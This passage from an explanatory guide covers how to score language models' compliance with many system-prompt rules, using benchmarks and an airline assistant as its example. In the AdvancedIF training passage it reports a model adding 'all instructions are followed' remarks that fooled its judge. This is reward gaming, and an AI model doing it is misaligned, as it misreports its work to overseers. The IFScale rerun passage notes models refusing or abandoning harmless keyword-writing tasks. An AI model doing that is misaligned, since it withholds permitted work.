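The rules account for only part of this loss. Qi and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with rules, without adding any rules. Six models still solved 93% to 98% of the reworded problems, compared with 87% to 91% of those with rules. This suggests that the rules themselves lowered each model's score by 3 to 8 points. Some of the remaining failures were formatting mistakes, in which a strict checker rejected a correct answer because, for example, it lacked units.

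It isn't clear why the rules interfere. Models put more attention on the text of the rules in failed attempts than in successful ones, especially near the end. The rules may have drawn attention away from the task, but a model might also attend to its instructions more once it has started to go wrong. The interference also doesn't appear everywhere. When Harada and colleagues added up to six style rules to programming tasks, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable.

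The airline should write down what each test conversation must achieve, such as giving the correct bag price or correctly refusing a refund, and check this separately from whether the model obeyed the rules. To find out whether the rules cause failures, it can run the same conversations without them. It should run the version without rules twice to see how much results vary by chance.

### Validating a checker against human labels

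The impossible prompts and handwritten replies described earlier can reveal a checker's obvious mistakes, but only human labels on real replies show how often it is wrong. The airline should validate the checker for each rule separately, because a perfect word counter can raise the average enough to hide a poor judge of legal advice.

1. Two people label each sampled reply for one rule, using the written definition of a breach and without seeing the checker's verdict. A third person settles disagreements.
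2. The sample includes replies that the checker passed and replies that it failed.
3. The tester counts misses and false alarms, scaling each group back up to its real size.
4. After any change to the checker, the tester repeats the process with new replies.

If the two people often disagree, the rule may be unclear. Wen and colleagues used a similar procedure with 22 students. The first round of labels had an agreement score of 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

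Suppose a judge checks 1,000 replies for P3, passing 950 and failing 50. People label all 50 failures and a random sample of 100 passes.

| Judge's verdict | Replies | Labeled | Breaches found | Estimated breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Kept | 950 | 100 | 3 | 28.5 |

The three breaches among 100 passes scale to about 28.5 among all 950. The judge therefore missed about 28.5 of 68.5 breaches, or 42%. It raised ten false alarms among about 931.5 replies that kept the rule, or 1.1%. The pass rate for P3 is about 93%, not the 95% the judge reported. Without this scaling, the miss rate would appear to be 3 out of 43, or 7%.

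This estimate rests on only three breaches. The miss rate would have been 19% if people had found one and 54% if they had found five. Labeling more of the replies that the judge passed would make the estimate more reliable, but this takes a lot of work when breaches are rare. The tester can also edit correct replies to break the rule, for example by adding a sentence about the customer's legal rights, and count how many the judge catches. Planted breaches may be easier to notice than real ones, so this test probably overstates how many real breaches the judge catches.

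A second judge model can't replace the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a model that gives only a probability for each permitted answer. On those errors, other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, when independent errors would have matched only about half the time. Two judges may agree that a reply contains no legal advice because both missed it.

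## Choosing between all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores

Even if the checker makes no mistakes, the tester must combine its verdicts into a score, and two reasonable scores can give very different impressions of the same assistant. Suppose assistants A and B each have ten rules that apply to every reply, and a tester checks 100 replies from each. A breaks one rule in each of 50 replies, while B breaks five rules in each of ten. Each fails 50 of 1,000 checks, so both have a per-rule pass rate of 95%, but A's all-rules pass rate is 50% and B's is 90%.

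B gives more customers a faultless reply, but A may be easier to fix. If all 50 of A's breaches are missing case numbers, the airline's software could add the numbers, and A's replies would then break no rules.

### How far apart the two scores can be

The first section showed that with twelve rules and a per-rule rate of 95%, the all-rules rate can lie anywhere from 40% to 95%. The same reasoning gives limits for any number of rules n and any per-rule rate p, as long as n rules apply to every reply. The average reply contains n(1 − p) breaches, so the all-rules rate is lowest when each breach spoils a different reply, and highest when every faulty reply breaks all n rules:

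1 − n(1 − p) ≤ all-rules pass rate ≤ p

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. The table gives the limits for a per-rule rate of 95%.

| Rules that apply | Lowest possible all-rules rate | If failures are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 40 | 0% | 13% | 95% |

Assistant A is at the lower limit for ten rules. With 20 rules, replies average exactly one breach, so every reply could contain one and none would pass.

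A tester can also work backward from a target all-rules rate to the per-rule rate it requires. If failures are independent, a 90% all-rules rate over 20 rules requires a per-rule rate of 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%. The lower limit gives almost the same answer without assuming independence. At 99.5% per rule, 20 rules produce an average of 0.1 breaches per reply, so at least 90% of replies must contain none. The operator can therefore allow about one breach in every 200 checks.

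The all-rules rate also can't exceed the pass rate of the rule that the model breaks most often. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts while following up to 20 rules from a list of 21. The small model DeepSeek-R1 8B had an average pass rate of 86% across the 21 rules. But it organized the text into lists with dashes only 7% of the time when told to, so at most 7% of its replies to prompts with that rule could have followed every rule.

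These limits can fail when the number of rules varies between replies. If 90 replies each keep their only rule and 10 replies each break all 20 of theirs, the per-rule rate is 90/290, or 31%, and the all-rules rate is 90%.

### The case for all-or-nothing

An operator usually wants the model to follow every rule, and only the all-rules rate measures how often it does. If a reply gives a customer bad legal advice, using her surname correctly doesn't help her. For the same reason, Vasileva calls the all-rules rate the one that matters for deployment.

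Some benchmarks report only the all-or-nothing score. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,645 conversations written by experts, each with a list of up to 20 criteria for the final reply. A reply passes only if a judge model rates it as meeting every criterion. In the 507 conversations that test rules in a system prompt, replies had to meet about ten criteria on average. GPT-5 passed 73% of these conversations, Gemini 3 Pro 67% and Claude 4 Sonnet 54%. GPT-5 had the highest average over all three parts of the benchmark, at 77.9%.

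These results date from November 2025, and newer models may well do better. The experts also kept only conversations in which a model had failed, so the scores probably understate how well these models handle ordinary requests. A score of 73% can also sound worse than it is, because one missed criterion fails the whole reply. If ten criteria apply to every reply and 27% of replies fail, the model meets between 73% and 97% of the criteria.

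He et al. also compared the two kinds of score as training rewards. They trained Llama 4 Maverick once with a reward for meeting every criterion and once with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. The all-or-nothing reward raised its AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1%, and the partial-credit reward raised it to 53.6%.

This is weak evidence for all-or-nothing scoring in general, because AdvancedIF uses an all-or-nothing score. The results also varied by type of instruction. Partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns (64.4% against 56.4%), but training with it lowered the model's score on complex single-turn requests from 60.7% to 49.8%.

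The same experiments show a practical advantage of all-or-nothing scoring. Early in training, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the judge, so the researchers added a criterion against such remarks. With an all-or-nothing reward, a reply that breaks this criterion fails even if it meets all the others. With partial credit and ten other criteria, the same reply would lose only an eleventh of its score.

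### Where all-or-nothing scoring breaks down

With enough rules, the all-rules rate falls to about zero for every model. Kutomanov describes Eliav's experiments, in which almost no replies from any of five models kept all 80 rules. Qi and colleagues found rates near zero for agent prompts longer than 6,000 words. A score of zero can't show which of two models is better or whether a new prompt has helped.

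An all-or-nothing score can also miss large improvements. Suppose a prompt has 40 rules and rewriting it raises the per-rule rate from 80% to 90%. The average reply now breaks four rules instead of eight. If failures are independent, the all-rules rate rises from 0.01% to 1.5%, so a test of 20 replies would probably find none that follow every rule, either before or after the rewrite.

The all-rules rate also counts all breaches equally. A reply that exceeds a 120-word limit by one word fails, and so does a reply that tells an injured passenger how much to sue for.

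Finally, the all-rules rate falls as the list of rules grows, even if the model follows each rule equally reliably. If a model keeps each rule 98% of the time and failures are independent, an airline with twelve rules has an all-rules rate of 78% and one with thirty has a rate of 55%. The second airline could raise its rate by deleting rules, which might simplify the list sensibly or remove a protection that customers need. To compare the two airlines, a tester can convert each all-rules rate to a per-rule rate by taking its nth root, where n is the number of rules. This gives 98% for both, but the conversion relies on the assumption that failures are independent.

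### What partial credit shows and hides

The per-rule rate still varies when almost no reply is perfect, so it can distinguish two models or prompts whose all-rules rates are both near zero. But it is an average, so it doesn't show what needs fixing. To find that out, the tester needs a separate rate for each rule or type of rule.

Scoring each rule separately can show which kinds of rules a model breaks and help explain why, which a count of faultless replies cannot do. In AgentIF, a benchmark of agent prompts by Qi and colleagues, o1-mini followed 60% of ordinary rules and 38% of conditional ones. To find out why conditional rules failed, the researchers took the ones that four models had broken, removed the conditions, and ran the prompts again with the rules always in force. In more than 30% of the failures, the model then followed the rule, so it had probably misjudged the condition.

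The per-rule rate rises when the operator adds rules that the model would have followed anyway. Suppose nine rules have an average pass rate of 90%. Adding three rules that the model always follows, such as a ban on swearing, raises the average to 92.5% without improving the replies. The all-rules rate stays the same.

Easy rules raise averages in published results too. In the study by Purpura and colleagues, all seven models followed six of the 21 rules, including avoiding contradictions and using positive language, at least 99% of the time. Without those six rules, DeepSeek-R1 8B's average falls from 86% to 81%.

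Rare but serious breaches barely change the per-rule rate. If the airline's assistant gives legal advice in ten of 1,000 replies and nine rules apply to each reply, these breaches lower the rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The all-rules rate shows them only slightly better, because it falls by at most one point. An airline that can't tolerate legal advice needs to count it separately.

Readers should also check what a published score measures. Purpura and colleagues describe their "prompt-level accuracy" as an estimate of how many replies follow every rule, but their formula calculates the share of rules each reply follows.

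### Weights and must-pass rules

One way to distinguish serious breaches from trivial ones is to give each rule a weight:

weighted score = total weight of the rules kept ÷ total weight of the rules that apply

Suppose the ban on legal advice (P3) has a weight of 10 and the other eight rules that apply to a reply each have a weight of 1. A reply whose only fault is legal advice scores 8/18, or 44%. One whose only fault is a missing case number scores 17/18, or 94%. Without weights, both replies would score 89%.

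Particular weights are hard to justify. A weight of 10 treats one piece of legal advice as equal to ten missing case numbers, and the airline's lawyers may not accept any such trade-off. He et al. mention weighted sums only as future work. An operator that uses weights should set them before seeing the results, then check whether doubling or halving them would change its decision.

Must-pass rules avoid the exchange altogether. The operator picks a few rules that a reply must never break, and scores each reply as follows:

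reply score = 0 if the reply breaks any must-pass rule; otherwise, the share of the other applicable rules that it keeps

The airline might choose L2 (never say "guarantee"), P2 (offer a human agent after an injury) and P3 as its must-pass rules. Reporting the results for must-pass rules and other rules separately is more informative than averaging these reply scores. In the five sample replies from the first section, the breaches were a missing currency code, an overlong reply and a missing case number. All five therefore kept every must-pass rule, and the per-rule rate for the other rules was 32/35, or 91%. These figures describe the assistant better than its all-rules rate of 40%, which could also have come from three replies that gave legal advice.

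The must-pass list has to stay short. If the airline marks all twelve rules as must-pass, its score is the same as the all-rules rate. An operator that already states priorities in its system prompt should use the same ones in its score. About a quarter of the prompts in AgentIF contain instructions about other instructions, such as which one takes precedence.

### Credit for near misses

A reply can also earn partial credit on a single rule. Vasileva gives a reply with 48 words a score of 0.96 when the target is 50, although it still fails the rule. One formula that gives this result is:

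credit = 1 − |actual − target| ÷ target, or zero if this is negative

Near-miss credit helps an operator rewrite a rule about length or number. If most failing replies are two or three words over the limit, the airline could ask the model for 110 words and keep 120 as the limit in the test. If they are twice the limit, the rule may be having no effect.

For most other purposes, near-miss credit makes a model look too good. In Vasileva's study, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 75% with near-miss credit, but its per-rule pass rate was 46% and its all-rules rate was 12%. Near-miss credit also means little for a rule that bans something. On the deliberately impossible prompts, models obeyed the rule against using a certain letter in 33% of cases but earned an average credit of 98%, because most of their text didn't contain the letter. Similarly, a reply that says "guarantee" once in 100 words would earn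 99% credit on L2.

A score can also give credit for near misses without anyone noticing. Purpura and colleagues used checkers that grade each rule on a scale and count any grade of at least 0.5 out of 1 as a pass. If a grade measures the share of the text that complies, a reply could pass with half its sentences over the length limit. An airline that uses graded verdicts should check a sample of the replies just above its threshold.

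### Rules that depend on one another

Following a rule sometimes doesn't help if the assistant has already broken an earlier one. Suppose the airline lets its assistant change bookings under three rules: list the details of the change, get an explicit yes from the customer, and then confirm the new flight. If the assistant leaves out the details, the customer says yes without knowing what the change is. An ordinary partial-credit score would still give the assistant credit for two rules out of three.

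Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced a score that takes this into account. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no questions about the replies. Its score works like this:

1. A program or judge model answers each question separately, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
2. Each answer is multiplied by the answers to all the questions it depends on. In a sequence of tasks, later questions depend on earlier ones. If an instruction offers alternatives, such as replying in English if a painting shows an animal and in Chinese if not, the questions about the right alternative depend on whether the model chose it.
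3. The score is the sum of the adjusted answers divided by the number of questions.

For the booking change, the adjusted score is zero out of three because both later rules depend on the missing details. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), a study of how reasoning affects instruction following, scores ComplexBench the same way.

To test the method, Wen and colleagues asked people to compare 500 pairs of replies and say which was better, or whether they were equally good. The dependency-aware score matched people's judgments on 61.4% of pairs, compared with 57.4% for the same score without dependencies. The adjustment helps a little, adding 20 matches, but the score still differs from people's judgments on more than a third of pairs.

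The adjustment never changes the all-rules rate, because it can turn a pass into a failure only if the reply has already failed an earlier question. An operator that reports only the all-rules rate can therefore ignore dependencies.

Wen and colleagues also applied all-or-nothing scoring to groups of prompts. Prompts in a group share the same conditional instruction, but each has an input that calls for a different alternative. A model passes the group only if it answers every prompt correctly. GPT-4, now an old model, passed 14.9% of groups on instructions with several layers of conditions. The method is still useful. For example, an assistant that transfers every customer to a human would pass all the tests that require a transfer, but it would fail every group that also includes a customer it should help itself.

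### Counting breaches per reply

The simplest alternative is to count how many replies contain no breaches, one breach, two, and so on. The table shows these counts for the two assistants from the start of this section, along with the counts expected if an assistant broke each of ten rules independently in 5% of replies.

| Breaches in the reply | Assistant A | Assistant B | Expected if independent |
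|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Both of the usual scores can be calculated from this table. The first row gives the all-rules rate. Each assistant averages 0.5 breaches per reply, so the per-rule rate is 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%.

The table also suggests where to look for the cause. B has ten times as many replies with three or more breaches as chance would produce, so something probably went wrong with those replies as a whole; for example, they may have been cut off. A has no replies with two breaches, which is consistent with a single rule failing half the time.

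Blending the two scores into one number loses this information. Vasileva tried the geometric mean, √(per-rule rate × all-rules rate), which is high only if both rates are high. It gives A 69% and B 92%. But she concluded that it added little, because it mainly gave higher scores to models whose replies the software had failed to extract properly. An operator that has both rates may as well report both.

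### When the two scores rank models differently

Models that follow more rules don't always produce more faultless replies. The AgentIF results of Qi and colleagues include some small reversals.

| Model | Per-rule pass rate | All-rules pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 19.9% |

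Of the 15 models, o1-mini had the highest per-rule rate and QwQ-32B had the highest all-rules rate, but QwQ-32B followed every rule in only about two more of the 707 prompts than o1-mini did. QwQ-32B followed every rule in about 35 more prompts than DeepSeek-R1, even though their per-rule rates are almost equal.

All these models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the finding that none fully followed even 30% of prompts is weak evidence about current models. Kutomanov still cited it in October 2026, alongside GPT-5's 77.9% on AdvancedIF. The two figures aren't comparable, because AgentIF has longer prompts, includes rules about software tools and was run on older models.

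AgentIF also shows how wrong it can be to assume that a model breaks each rule independently. In its tests, o1-mini followed 59.8% of individual rules. Under independence, it would follow every rule in a prompt of average length, which has 11.9 rules, about 0.2% of the time. It actually followed every rule in 26.9% of prompts. This is partly because some prompts have fewer rules and conditional rules often don't apply. Failures probably also cluster in difficult prompts. An operator therefore can't reliably calculate one rate from a published figure for the other.

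The reversals in Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, are much larger. The table gives each model's rank among 15 in brackets.

| Model | Per-rule pass rate | All-rules pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% (1st) | 64.2% (1st) |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% (2nd) | 49.6% (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6% (3rd) | 24.1% (5th) |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% (4th) | 31.6% (4th) |
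| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% (6th) | 12.4% (12th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% (11th) | 39.4% (3rd) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's two ranks probably differ because it used the required answer tags in only 47% of its replies. The software scored the full text of the others, including any reasoning, and such text can break many rules at once. This lowers the per-rule rate a lot, but each reply counts only once against the all-rules rate. Missing replies can't explain the difference, because Gemini replied to all 4,527 prompts.

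Vasileva gives this explanation in one appendix and calls the small gap between Gemini's two rates an artifact, but says in another that Gemini combines rules more reliably than models with higher per-rule rates. The tags probably don't fully explain the small gap. If every untagged reply had failed, Gemini would have needed about 84% of its tagged replies to be faultless to reach 39.4%, and even GPT-5.5 reached only 64.2% overall. Either some untagged replies passed, or Gemini used the tags mostly on easy prompts. Calculating both rates for the tagged replies alone would help settle the question.

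The method of averaging can also change which model ranks higher. The per-rule rate pools all checks, so a prompt with twelve rules counts twelve times as much as a prompt with one. In the all-rules rate, each prompt counts once. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 90.5% of rules when a prompt had only one and 17.9% when it had twelve, while Llama 3.1 405B went from 62.4% to 37.3%. In a test with equal numbers of one-rule and twelve-rule prompts, pooling the checks would give Gemini 23% and Llama 39%. Averaging the two rates instead would give Gemini 54% and Llama 50%.

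Averaging probably can't explain why Gemini also beat Claude 4.6 Opus on the all-rules rate. Claude followed a larger share of the rules at every rule count from three to twelve, so its breaches must have been spread over more replies. Gemini's ranks therefore most likely result from both clustered failures, at least partly due to the missing tags, and a per-rule rate that gives long prompts more weight.

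The two scores can also rank models the same way, as Harada and colleagues found when they gave models up to ten rules. The rankings will usually agree if every model gets the same number of rules and the models' failures cluster to a similar degree. An airline comparing models on its own prompt meets the first condition fairly well. If the rankings still disagree, it should read the replies that break the most rules before choosing a model.

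### Matching the score to the purpose

The airline should choose its main score before it runs the tests, or it may be tempted to report whichever looks best. It should also keep every individual verdict so that it can calculate any of these scores. For near-miss credit, it also needs the measured lengths or counts.

| Purpose | Main score | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to launch | Share of replies that keep every must-pass rule, and the all-rules rate | Every must-pass breach, read by a person |
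| Finding rules to rewrite | Pass rate of each rule | Near-miss credit for limits on length or number |
| Comparing models on one prompt | All-rules rate and per-rule rate | Number of breaches per reply |
| Improving a long prompt that almost no reply follows fully | Average number of breaches per reply | Must-pass rules |
| Comparing prompts with different numbers of rules | Per-rule rate for the rules they share | All-rules rate for each full prompt |
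| Testing a procedure with several steps | Dependency-aware score | The first step that fails |
| Testing conditional rules | Share of groups in which every prompt passes | Separate results with and without the trigger |

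## Measuring how failures grow as rules are added

The airline can't use an all-rules rate measured with twelve rules to predict the rate when its list grows to thirty. The rate will almost certainly fall because each added rule is another chance to fail, and a load effect, where the model follows each rule less reliably as the list grows, would lower it further. To measure the drop, a tester has to change the number of rules while keeping everything else the same.

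### Changing only the rule count

The tasks should be the same at every rule count. In ManyIFEval, for example, Harada and colleagues use each of 216 writing tasks at every rule count from one to ten, which makes 2,160 prompts.

The rules should also be equally difficult at every count. MOSAIC, the benchmark that Purpura and colleagues used for their marketing emails and product reviews, is a good model. They built it in three steps:

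1. Combine four kinds of text with eight products, which gives 32 tasks.
2. For each task, draw between one and 20 rules from a list of 21 and arrange them in different orders. This produced 765,472 prompts.
3. Select 4,000 of these so that each rule appears about equally often at every rule count and with every task.

Each rule also appears about equally often at every position in the list. This balance is approximate because choosing a prompt fixes the positions of all its rules at once.

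Balancing how often each rule appears doesn't balance how often pairs of rules appear together. A given pair of the 21 rules appears in about 0.5% of two-rule prompts but 90% of 20-rule prompts. Some pairs are hard to follow together. In nearly all the models, for example, success at using required keywords was negatively correlated with success at reaching a set level of reading ease. Nearly all the models followed a smaller share of their rules once a prompt had more than 15 rules, and such pairs may explain part of the drop.

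Eliav's VeyraBench, which tests five models with 10 to 160 rules, shows the problem with an unbalanced mix of rules. Every prompt asks for a short essay and includes the same five rules on word count, paragraph count, first word, closing sentence and exclamation marks. All the other rules require or forbid particular words, which is easier. The five fixed rules make up half of a ten-rule prompt but only 3% of a 160-rule prompt, so the per-rule rate could rise as the list grows even if the model followed no rule more often. Eliav mainly reports the all-rules rate for this reason, but the changing mix also makes that rate harder to interpret.

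The airline can balance its own twelve rules exactly by arranging them randomly in a circle. To make prompts with six rules, it starts at each rule in turn and takes six in a row. This gives twelve prompts in which each rule appears six times, once in each position. The same method works for any other rule count. Neighbors in the circle usually appear together, so the airline should repeat the test with a second random circle. It should use the same customer messages throughout and make sure they trigger the conditional rules. If they don't, the number of rules that apply will grow more slowly than the number in the prompt.

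The output limit must also be high enough for the longest lists of rules. When Vasileva gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a higher limit, the rate at which the model obeyed every rule first fell below 50% at five rules instead of three.

### Separating accumulation from load

In VeyraBench, Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of replies with ten rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. If failures were independent and each rule stayed as reliable as it was among ten, Sonnet 5 would have followed all four sets of ten rules in 0.938⁴, or 77%, of replies. Having more rules to break would therefore explain a drop from 94% to 77%, but not the further drop to 24%. Under the same assumption of independence, the average rule failed in 0.6% of replies with ten rules and 3.5% with 40.

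This calculation treats all rules as equally difficult. If Sonnet 5's failures at ten rules all came from the five fixed rules, the rate would stay at 94% as word rules were added. If they all came from the five word rules, the 35 word rules in a 40-rule prompt would reduce the rate to 0.938⁷, or 64%. The measured rate is far below even 64%. The next table repeats the calculation for all five models.

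| Model | Measured at 10 rules | Measured at 40 rules | Accumulation alone, equal rules | Accumulation alone, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 23.8% | 77% | 64–94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 31.2% | 71% | 55–92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 11.9% | 52% | 32–85% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 10.0% | 28% | 11–73% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 9.4% | 12% | 2–59% |

Each measured rate comes from 160 replies. The first three models did much worse than accumulation predicts. Qwen 35B's rate is at the edge of its predicted range, and Qwen 27B's is well inside. Qwen 27B failed so often at ten rules that accumulation alone could have produced a rate close to the one measured at 40. Testers therefore need to work out how much accumulation would explain before they treat a low all-rules rate as evidence of a load effect.

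A more direct test is to track compliance with the same rules as others are added. Eliav reports that the score still collapses by the time there are 80 rules when only the five fixed rules count toward it. Accumulation can't explain this, because the number of scored rules stays at five.

Kutomanov cites ManyIFEval results for GPT-4o that show both effects. The model's per-rule rate fell from 94% with one rule to 85% with ten. If it had stayed at 94%, accumulation alone would have reduced the all-rules rate to 0.94¹⁰, or 54%. The same calculation with 85% gives 20%, close to the measured 21%, so the two effects lowered the all-rules rate by roughly equal amounts.

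A tester should do this calculation separately for each model. In Vasileva's study, the 15 models together followed 41% of rules when given eight. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power predicts that fewer than 0.1% of replies would follow all eight, but 5.7% did. Much of this gap could come from averaging strong and weak models. For example, if one model follows 95% of rules and another follows 10%, their average of 52.5% predicts that 0.6% of replies will follow all eight. Separate calculations predict 66% for the first model and almost 0% for the second, which average to 33%.

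A rise in failures as rules are added doesn't prove that a model is losing track of them. Kutomanov argues that when rules govern the same text, each one narrows what the model can write, so the task gets harder. One of his examples comes from Harada and colleagues' programming tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under a length limit 99% and 97% of the time when this was the only style rule. With five other style rules, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. The drop could come from the number of rules or from one particular rule, such as the one requiring a license notice. Kutomanov argues that one can't tell from such data how much of the drop reflects the model's limits.

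### Checking that a perfect reply was possible

Contradictory rules cause failures that can look like an effect of adding more rules. Both Vasileva and Harada et al. screened out such rules, but Eliav describes no such check. A VeyraBench prompt might, for example, forbid a word that the required closing sentence contains.

At 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced three perfect replies out of 160 and Qwen 27B produced one, so at least some of these prompts were possible to satisfy. (Eliav's abstract gives both rates as zero.) No model produced a perfect reply at 120 or 160 rules, which could reflect the models' limits, impossible prompts or both.

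Impossible prompts are a less likely explanation at 40 rules. If rules were equally difficult and there were no load effect, about 69% of the 40-rule prompts would have to be impossible to bring Sonnet 5 down from 77% to 24%. A program could check whether a prompt is possible by assembling a text from the required opening, words and closing sentence. The text wouldn't need to make sense, because none of the listed rules requires it to.

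Contradictions among the word rules can't explain why models stopped following the five fixed rules, but dozens of required words might make it hard to stay within the word limit.

### Forecasting the pass rate for a longer list

Harada and colleagues tested several ways to predict the all-rules rate. They made the predictions from about half of the ManyIFEval prompts and checked them on the other half, which had different writing tasks. The table gives the average error across six models; an error of 0.10 means ten percentage points.

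| Method | Error at 5 rules | Error at 10 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the pass rates of the rules measured alone | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Multiply their pass rates measured among the same number of rules | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Logistic curve in the rule count | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The first method ignores the load effect, and its error at ten rules is close to the gap between 54% and 21% for GPT-4o. An airline that tested its rules one at a time and multiplied the results could be off by as much.

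The second method is accurate because it includes the load effect. Its accuracy also suggests that failures within ten-rule prompts were close to independent. However, the method requires results from ten-rule prompts, so a tester can use it to predict the rate for new combinations of ten rules but not for a longer list.

The beta-binomial model lets the chance of following a rule vary instead of treating it as fixed. It doesn't use any information about which rules are in the prompt. Neither does the logistic curve, which uses only the rule count:

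ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a + b × n

Here P is the all-rules rate, and the tester fits a and b to the results at the rule counts already tested. Suppose the airline's assistant follows every rule in 90% of replies with four rules and 60% with eight. The left side is 2.20 at four rules and 0.41 at eight, so it falls by about 1.79 for every four rules added. At twelve rules it would be −1.39, or an all-rules rate of 20%. Accumulation alone, starting from the eight-rule result, would give 46%.

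Adding the identity of the rules in each prompt as an input to the logistic model reduced its error only from 0.04 to 0.03 at five rules, and not at all at ten. A benchmark that mixes similar rules at random can therefore do without this information. But an operator chooses its rules, and the curve will be badly wrong if the thirteenth is one that the language model nearly always breaks.

Forecasts also get less accurate the further they extrapolate. When Harada and colleagues predicted the ten-rule rate from prompts with up to nine rules, the average error was 0.03. With up to seven rules it was 0.09, and with up to five it was 0.15. A curve fitted to the airline's first twelve rules is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle thirty. The airline could test longer lists now by adding rules it might adopt.

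The method needed only about 500 prompts (50 tasks at each of ten rule counts) to give stable predictions for ManyIFEval. Adding more prompts improved the predictions little.

### Hundreds or thousands of keywords

In the longest lists of rules that researchers have tested, each rule names a keyword to include in a business report. IFScale, the benchmark from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, takes its keywords from US company filings and uses a program to check whether each one appears. The researchers tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 keywords, in steps of ten, with five different sets of keywords at each length.

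The per-rule rate declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly every word until the list reached 150 or more, then declined and became less consistent, a pattern called threshold decay. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily, which is called linear decay. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply at first and then leveled off between 7% and 15%, which is called exponential decay.

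Perfect reports were probably much rarer. At 99% per word, and with independent failures, only 22% of reports would contain all of 150 words.

The researchers also asked for a new report whenever a model refused, only listed the words or wrote a report that a judge model found incoherent. The scores therefore cover only reports that passed this screening, whereas a customer would see the first attempt. With 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. Long lists also slowed some models, with o3 taking 26 seconds for ten words and 220 seconds for 250.

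Arize, a vendor of software for monitoring AI agents, reran IFScale in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Its staff first repeated the original test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their results differed from the published ones by less than three points on short lists and about ten points at 500 words. In the rerun, newer models scored 100% at 500 words, compared with 68% for the best model in the original study.

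Arize used a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find the new limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and omitted nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at counts up to 5,000, except for a dip at 4,000.

The improvement up to 500 words is convincing, because Arize used the original prompt and vocabulary and roughly reproduced the old scores. The results for longer lists are less certain. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because Opus was refusing some prompts, Arize removed words that a moderation tool had flagged as dangerous, but it still had to retry many prompts. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through a report with a note that the request was impractical. A 99% score at 5,000 words still means about 50 are missing. Arize also acknowledges that including words is only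 a proxy for following other kinds of instructions.

### Varied rules and the half-success point

GPT-5.5 did much worse on the more varied rules of Constraint Saturation Evaluation, Vasileva's benchmark with 36 types of rule. The average per-rule rate of the 15 models closely followed this formula:

per-rule pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(n − 1)

In Vasileva's formula, each added rule reduces the rate to 92.2% of its previous value, which gives 72% for one rule, 41% for eight and 29% for twelve. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight rules, and its average error for nine to twelve was only 0.2 percentage points. The rate of obeying all the rules at once fell much faster, from 70.7% with one rule to 5.7% with eight and less than 2% with eleven.

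The half-success point, the smallest number of rules at which a model's all-rules rate falls below 50%, is a convenient way to compare models. It was seven for GPT-5.5, six for Claude 4.7 Opus, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three or fewer for the other twelve models.

The formula describes an average, and few models match it. Claude 4.7 Opus kept 97.7% of its per-rule rate with each added rule, while DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 72.1%. Ten of the 15 models did better at twelve rules than their own formulas predicted, because they continued to follow some easy rules. An earlier version of Vasileva's study, with 30 types of rule and 14 models, fitted a curve that levels off at about 16%. The shape of the decline therefore depends on which models and rules are tested.

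Compliance with some rules held up much better than with others as more were added. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule and 90% of the time on average across all rule counts. They wrote the right number of sentences 100% of the time when given only that rule, but only 54% on average. Vasileva found that compliance fell fastest for rules that require a model to keep count throughout its reply. As the airline's list grows, models may follow its ban on "guarantee" (L2) more reliably than its word limit (F1).

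### Rules that don't affect one another

Kutomanov designed a test in which extra rules make the task harder only by giving the model more rules to follow. The model receives meaningless text made of common nouns, along with rules such as "replace every *lake* with *stone*". No rule affects what another requires, and each replacement is either right or wrong.

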